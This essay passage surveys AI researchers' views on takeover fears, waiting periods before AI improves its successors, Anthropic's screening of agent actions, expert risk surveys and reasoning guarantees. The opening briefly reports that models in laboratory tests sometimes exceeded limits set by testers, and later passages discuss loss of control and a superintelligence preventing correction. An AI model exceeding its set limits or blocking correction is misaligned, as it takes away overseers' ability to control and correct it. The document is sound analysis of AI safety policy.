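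No company has reported a system that completes Dietterich's fourth step by giving its successors autonomy and resources without human involvement. But the essay draws too sharp a line there, because the loop can accelerate a good deal even while people approve every round. At Anthropic, people decide what each new model may use, and METR still estimated that progress had doubled in speed.

Anthropic's figures give some support to Dietterich's view that engineers can restrict a new system. The company screens every action before its agents carry it out, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion actions. The number of harmful actions that got through is unknown, and in laboratory tests models have sometimes exceeded the limits their testers set.

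### A waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that would include a limit on how fast AI systems can improve their successors. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models, and a government agency could extend the wait substantially. Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day version. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the company's security and the model's alignment (how well the model's goals match what its developers intend).

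Amodei and Dietterich both want to intervene before a new system builds the next one. But Dietterich would hold back resources until people understand the system, however long that takes, while Amodei would end the wait after a set time unless the agency extends it. Amodei would also regulate the use of AI for design research, though Dietterich thought such regulation would be too hard to enforce. Amodei also wants to place outside evaluators inside AI companies with access like that of employees, which might make enforcement easier.

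The wait may not gain much time. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested it in a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project, Lifland's group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays were this short because researchers could keep using the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. Häggström, a mathematician who wants the companies to stop altogether, calculated more simply that if six more generations of models remain before people lose control, 14-day waits would add up to 84 days.

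Amodei considers stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also called a six-week delay "very substantial", given that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Dietterich's essay does not deal with this kind of competition. An AI company may lose its lead by waiting, while an engineer who limits an untested device usually loses little.

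## Why were Veloso and Kambhampati more sceptical of takeover fears?

Dietterich thought people could cause an intelligence explosion if they built the right kind of system, but Veloso doubted that they would soon build even the general-purpose machine that most of the fears assume. She explained why in June 2015, at a debate in Washington organised by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank. ITIF's invitation, *Are Super Intelligent Computers Really A Threat to Humanity?*, contrasted the fears of Musk and Gates with the view that such fears were "hyperbolic nonsense". The other panellists were Stuart Russell, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Georgia Tech roboticist Ronald Arkin and ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson.

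According to FedScoop's *Is artificial intelligence a threat?*, Veloso said researchers could make computers very good at particular tasks, such as chess, but the computers could probably do little else. She did not think "the integration of all the capabilities", including natural language and planning, was "within the future". In January, Selman had come close to the opposite conclusion because machine perception had started to work.

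Selman's guess was better, since by 2026 a single language model could hold a conversation, write software and plan its own work on long tasks. Veloso's doubt holds up better for robots, her own subject. In 2025 Alan Mackworth, another former AAAI president, wrote that nobody could yet build a robot with human-level performance across a broad range of tasks, though he saw no intrinsic obstacle.

Veloso also argued that every technology carries some danger, and gave texting and hair dryers as examples. According to ITIF's summary of the debate, *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?*, she thought the benefits of most technologies outweigh the risks and wanted more research funding to build protections into future AI.

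Russell compared AI to nuclear weapons and climate change, where the damage can become irreversible. The main weakness of the hair dryer example is that a manufacturer can recall a faulty hair dryer. Russell said that whether AI becomes a threat depends on what people choose to build, and that they will find it hard to give machines the right goals when they disagree about values themselves. Soares said he was not asking anyone to stop. He complained that the world spent billions of dollars a year on making AI more capable and very little on making its goals fit human ones.

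Neither argument depends on superintelligence being close, so Veloso's doubts about timing don't rebut them. She and Soares were close on the practical question, since both wanted more work on safety. Atkinson disagreed more sharply. He accused some of the panellists of Luddism and warned that talk of doomsday could dry up research funds. Arkin thought AI researchers were "an arrogant crew" who needed outside help, and suggested applicants for National Science Foundation grants should explain the social implications of their work. The panellists' estimates of when superhuman machines might arrive ranged from 5 to 150 years.

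### Robots that explain their decisions

In the same week, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced its grants, including Veloso's. Her project dealt with robots that work among people, and she planned to test her ideas on small quadcopters and on CoBots, her group's mobile service robots. In her project summary, published by FLI, she argues that people will need to see why such a robot acted as it did before they can trust or correct it.

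Her robots kept a timed record of what their sensors detected and what they did. She proposed to write programs that would search this record when someone asked a question, then construct an explanation from the recorded data, the structure of the robot's control software, and the robot's uncertainty about its surroundings. Suppose a robot delivers a package late and someone asks why. The record might show that the robot estimated an 80% chance that something was blocking the corridor and therefore took a longer route. If the obstacle was only a shadow, the engineers know to fix the robot's vision, not its route planning.

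This kind of explanation comes from a record of what happened, so it is more trustworthy than a machine's unsupported account of itself. But the method relies on control software that engineers wrote and understand, so it would not transfer easily to a language model, whose behaviour comes mostly from training. It also depends on people still being able to correct the robot once they know what went wrong, which a superintelligence might prevent.

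The robots in Veloso's project already combined perception, reasoning and movement, so she did not doubt integration in general, but she doubted that anyone would soon combine everything.

Taking the grant did not mean that Veloso shared Musk's fears. In her comment for the announcement, she said she was glad to work on "increasing the transparency of AI robotic systems" and did not mention superintelligence. Even FLI's president, Max Tegmark, said in the announcement that the danger of the Terminator scenario was that it distracted from real issues, not that it would happen.

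### Kambhampati's objections to Musk

Kambhampati's first known comments on the alarm date from 2017, when he was AAAI president. That July, Musk told a meeting of US governors that AI was "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization". Inverse's *A.I. Scientists to Elon Musk* gives Kambhampati's response, which contains five separate claims:

- Musk's concerns focus on "rather far-fetched" scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over.
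- Most AI researchers also think that Musk is needlessly alarmist.
- The Obama administration left such worries out of its 2016 report on AI because they are not a valid concern.
- Musk's "megaphone" is distorting the public debate.
- It is still reasonable for "a small set of people" to think about these worries.

Kambhampati called the scenarios far-fetched but gave Inverse no technical argument for this, such as Dietterich's about complexity or Veloso's about integration. His case therefore depends heavily on the views of other researchers and the White House, which can be checked.

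An interview Kambhampati had given a month earlier, Arizona State University's *Potential world-changing impacts of artificial intelligence raise promising possibilities and societal challenges*, helps explain his complaint about distortion. He said that Musk had started the trend of AI fears and that Hawking had "chimed in". He did not share their pessimism, but he also thought that the former chess champion Garry Kasparov was too optimistic in expecting AI to free people for creative work. New technology had created jobs in the past, but Kambhampati was not certain that it would do so again. He expected truck drivers, radiologists and paralegals to lose work to machines.

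He also worried that AI would worsen social biases, the concentration of wealth and people's alienation from one another. Like Arkin, he thought AI experts should not deal with such questions alone. He researched "human-aware" AI, systems that understand the people they work with well enough to help rather than replace them.

He expected AI to become very powerful, but he objected to which danger got the attention. However, he offered no evidence that attention to one danger reduces attention to the others, and people worried about present harms have long campaigned against autonomous weapons together with people worried about extinction.

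### The White House report

Kambhampati was referring to the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). It does briefly discuss superintelligence, describing how AI systems might design better ones until people can no longer understand or control them, leaving humanity "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". It then concludes that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

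So the authors considered the worry and set it aside rather than leaving it out. The claim that the report "neglects to talk about" superintelligence is in Inverse's words, so the mistake may be the reporter's. Kambhampati's phrase about organisations such as AAAI, "a conspicuous lack of obsession", would describe the report fairly.

The White House report "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence" gives two reasons for setting aside fears of superintelligence. It describes general AI, able to match people at every kind of intellectual task, as at least decades away, and its covering letter calls it "very unlikely" within 20 years. It also recommends almost exactly the same government policies whether or not the fears are justified, namely dealing with existing security, privacy and safety problems and investing in research on longer-term capabilities.

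That was a good argument in 2016, but it works only while the policies are the same, and by 2026 they no longer were. Amodei's proposal that companies wait before using a new model to improve the next one is hard to justify by worries about privacy or bias. A government deciding whether to accept such a rule needs a view on whether people could lose control of AI.

The council had also asked researchers which signs would show that general AI was approaching. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reproduces the answers. One sign was a single system that could do a wider range of loosely defined tasks. Another was a single method to replace the separate ones used for different AI problems, which is close to the integration Veloso doubted. A third was "transfer learning", in which a program applies what it learned on one task to many others. Language models have since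 made a great deal of progress on all of these, so the council's reason for waiting has weakened.

MIRI worried about superintelligence far more than Kambhampati did, but both could cite the same page of the report with approval. MIRI called the report "very promising" because its authors acknowledged the debate and recommended long-term research.

### What AI researchers thought

Kambhampati said that most researchers agreed with him, and Stephen Smith had made a similar claim in a 2016 submission to the White House under AAAI's name, part of which MIRI also reproduced. Smith wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence as Bostrom described it, and that nobody should curtail research because of "false perceptions of threat". He also asked for a new, funded discipline of AI safety engineering and suggested that the government consider limiting the speed and scale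 of automated decisions in some settings so that people could oversee them.

One survey seemed to support the claim directly. In March 2016, AAAI sent 193 of its fellows a question from Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, about when "we will achieve Superintelligence". Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*. Etzioni concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

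In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell objected that Etzioni had asked experts when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" and was very worried. They added that one could equally report that 75% of the experts expected superintelligence, and that nobody ignores climate change because its worst effects are decades away.

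Dafoe and Russell preferred Bostrom's survey of the most cited AI researchers. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". Bostrom did ask about harm, but an outcome can be bad on balance and still fall far short of extinction, so the answers don't show that these researchers expected a catastrophe.

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* describes a better test, a larger survey from the year before Kambhampati spoke. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be extremely bad. Nearly half wanted the field to do more safety research, and only 11% thought safety research already had too high a priority.

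Kambhampati was therefore right that most researchers considered a catastrophe unlikely. Many may well have found Musk alarmist too, though the survey did not ask about him. But 5% is high for something "far-fetched" when the outcome could be human extinction, and far too many researchers wanted more safety research to be called a small set of people.

The figure has hardly changed. In the 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), researchers split participants among three versions of a question about extinction. In one version, participants estimated the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

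The organisers of that public event, held at Harvard, asked their audience a similar question beforehand and got a mean of 50.5%. People who choose to attend a talk on AI risk are not typical, and the comparison shows how much a survey's results depend on who answers.

Expert opinion is a weak guide here for other reasons too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers' median date for human-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047. A forecast that moved 13 years in one year was not very firm. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, those who knew least about the main ideas in AI safety were the least worried about catastrophe. This might mean that learning the arguments makes people more worried, or only that worried people are more likely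 to read about the subject.

### The leaders' letter and the 2025 panel

Kautz, Veloso, Dietterich and Kambhampati all signed the same statement in April 2023. A few weeks earlier, the Future of Life Institute had published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that called for a halt to the training of the most powerful systems. Nineteen current and former leaders of AAAI then wrote what they called "a balanced perspective", which AAAI published. Their statement is the only text on AI's dangers known to carry all four presidents' names.

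The signatories list errors, biased recommendations, threats to privacy, new tools for "bad actors" and effects on jobs. They don't mention extinction or superintelligence. They ask governments to fund research and "insightfully regulate applications", and they ask companies to give university researchers access to their models. Only their request that the field study both the short-term and "longer-term effects of AI" leaves room for larger worries. As with the 2015 letter, people could sign this statement for different reasons. Selman signed both it and the call for a pause.

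Two years later, Dietterich, Kambhampati and Kautz served on another AAAI panel, which had 24 members and was chaired by the outgoing president, Francesca Rossi. Veloso was not a member. Rossi presented the panel's work at AAAI's 2025 conference (Smith 2025, *Report on the future of AI research*). In the panel's chapter on ethics and safety, Vincent Conitzer and Russell offer a historical explanation for attitudes like Veloso's and Kambhampati's. They write that the field had been through several slumps after promising too much, so its researchers learned to avoid speculating about the future and left that to philosophers such as Bostrom. They also judge that advances in language models have made some of this speculation "no longer" futuristic (AAAI 2025).

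That history explains why a researcher of Kambhampati's generation might distrust talk of takeover, but we can't judge from it whether the distrust was justified. We also can't infer from his place on the panel that he agreed with this chapter.

The panel also surveyed AAAI's community and received 475 replies. TechSpot reports that 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that adding computing power and data to current approaches would produce general AI. About 70% opposed halting research on general AI until it was fully safe, but 77% gave priority to systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits. Kambhampati could cite these results to support his dislike of alarm. But the 76% figure is about one route to general AI, not its dangers, so like Etzioni's survey, it can't show that takeover fears are far-fetched.

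### Can language models reason?

Kambhampati's later scepticism is mostly about whether language models can plan and reason reliably. He, Christian Bessiere and Holger Hoos led the panel's chapter on reasoning. They distinguish sound reasoning, in which correct premises guarantee a correct conclusion, from plausible reasoning, in which the conclusion is only likely to be right. Older programs for checking computer chips or solving scheduling problems use sound reasoning. The three authors call the results of language models "quite remarkable" but say the models' reasoning is of the plausible kind, "with no guarantees".

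The difference matters most in long tasks. Suppose a model gets each step of a plan right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent. A 100-step plan then has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of containing no errors. If a separate program can reliably check finished plans, the model can keep generating plans until one passes, which takes about three attempts on average. Without such a program, nobody knows which plans are correct.

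Bessiere, Hoos and Kambhampati wanted more research on adding such guarantees, either in advance or by checking afterwards. But only 37% of those who answered the panel's question said that a process must guarantee correct results to count as reasoning, so part of the dispute over whether language models reason is about what "reasoning" means.

Systems without such guarantees can still achieve a great deal, as Claude's share of Anthropic's research work shows. Experts disagree widely about how far these systems will get. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports a 2025 survey about the Millennium Prize Problems, famous problems in mathematics. A quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving one by 2040, and another quarter gave it only 30%. But people and programs can check a proof, so success in mathematics doesn't remove the need for guarantees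 elsewhere. In AI research, METR found that models did better on tasks with checkable answers than on tasks that need judgement.

None of this settles how likely a takeover is. A model that plans badly may be less able to seize control of anything, so Kambhampati's doubts could support his view of Musk. But companies also give such models access to real systems and let them work alone. The chapter describes guarantees as "particularly important for autonomously operating AI agents", and for those agents such doubts are a reason for more caution, because an agent can do harm with a bad plan as well as with a good one.
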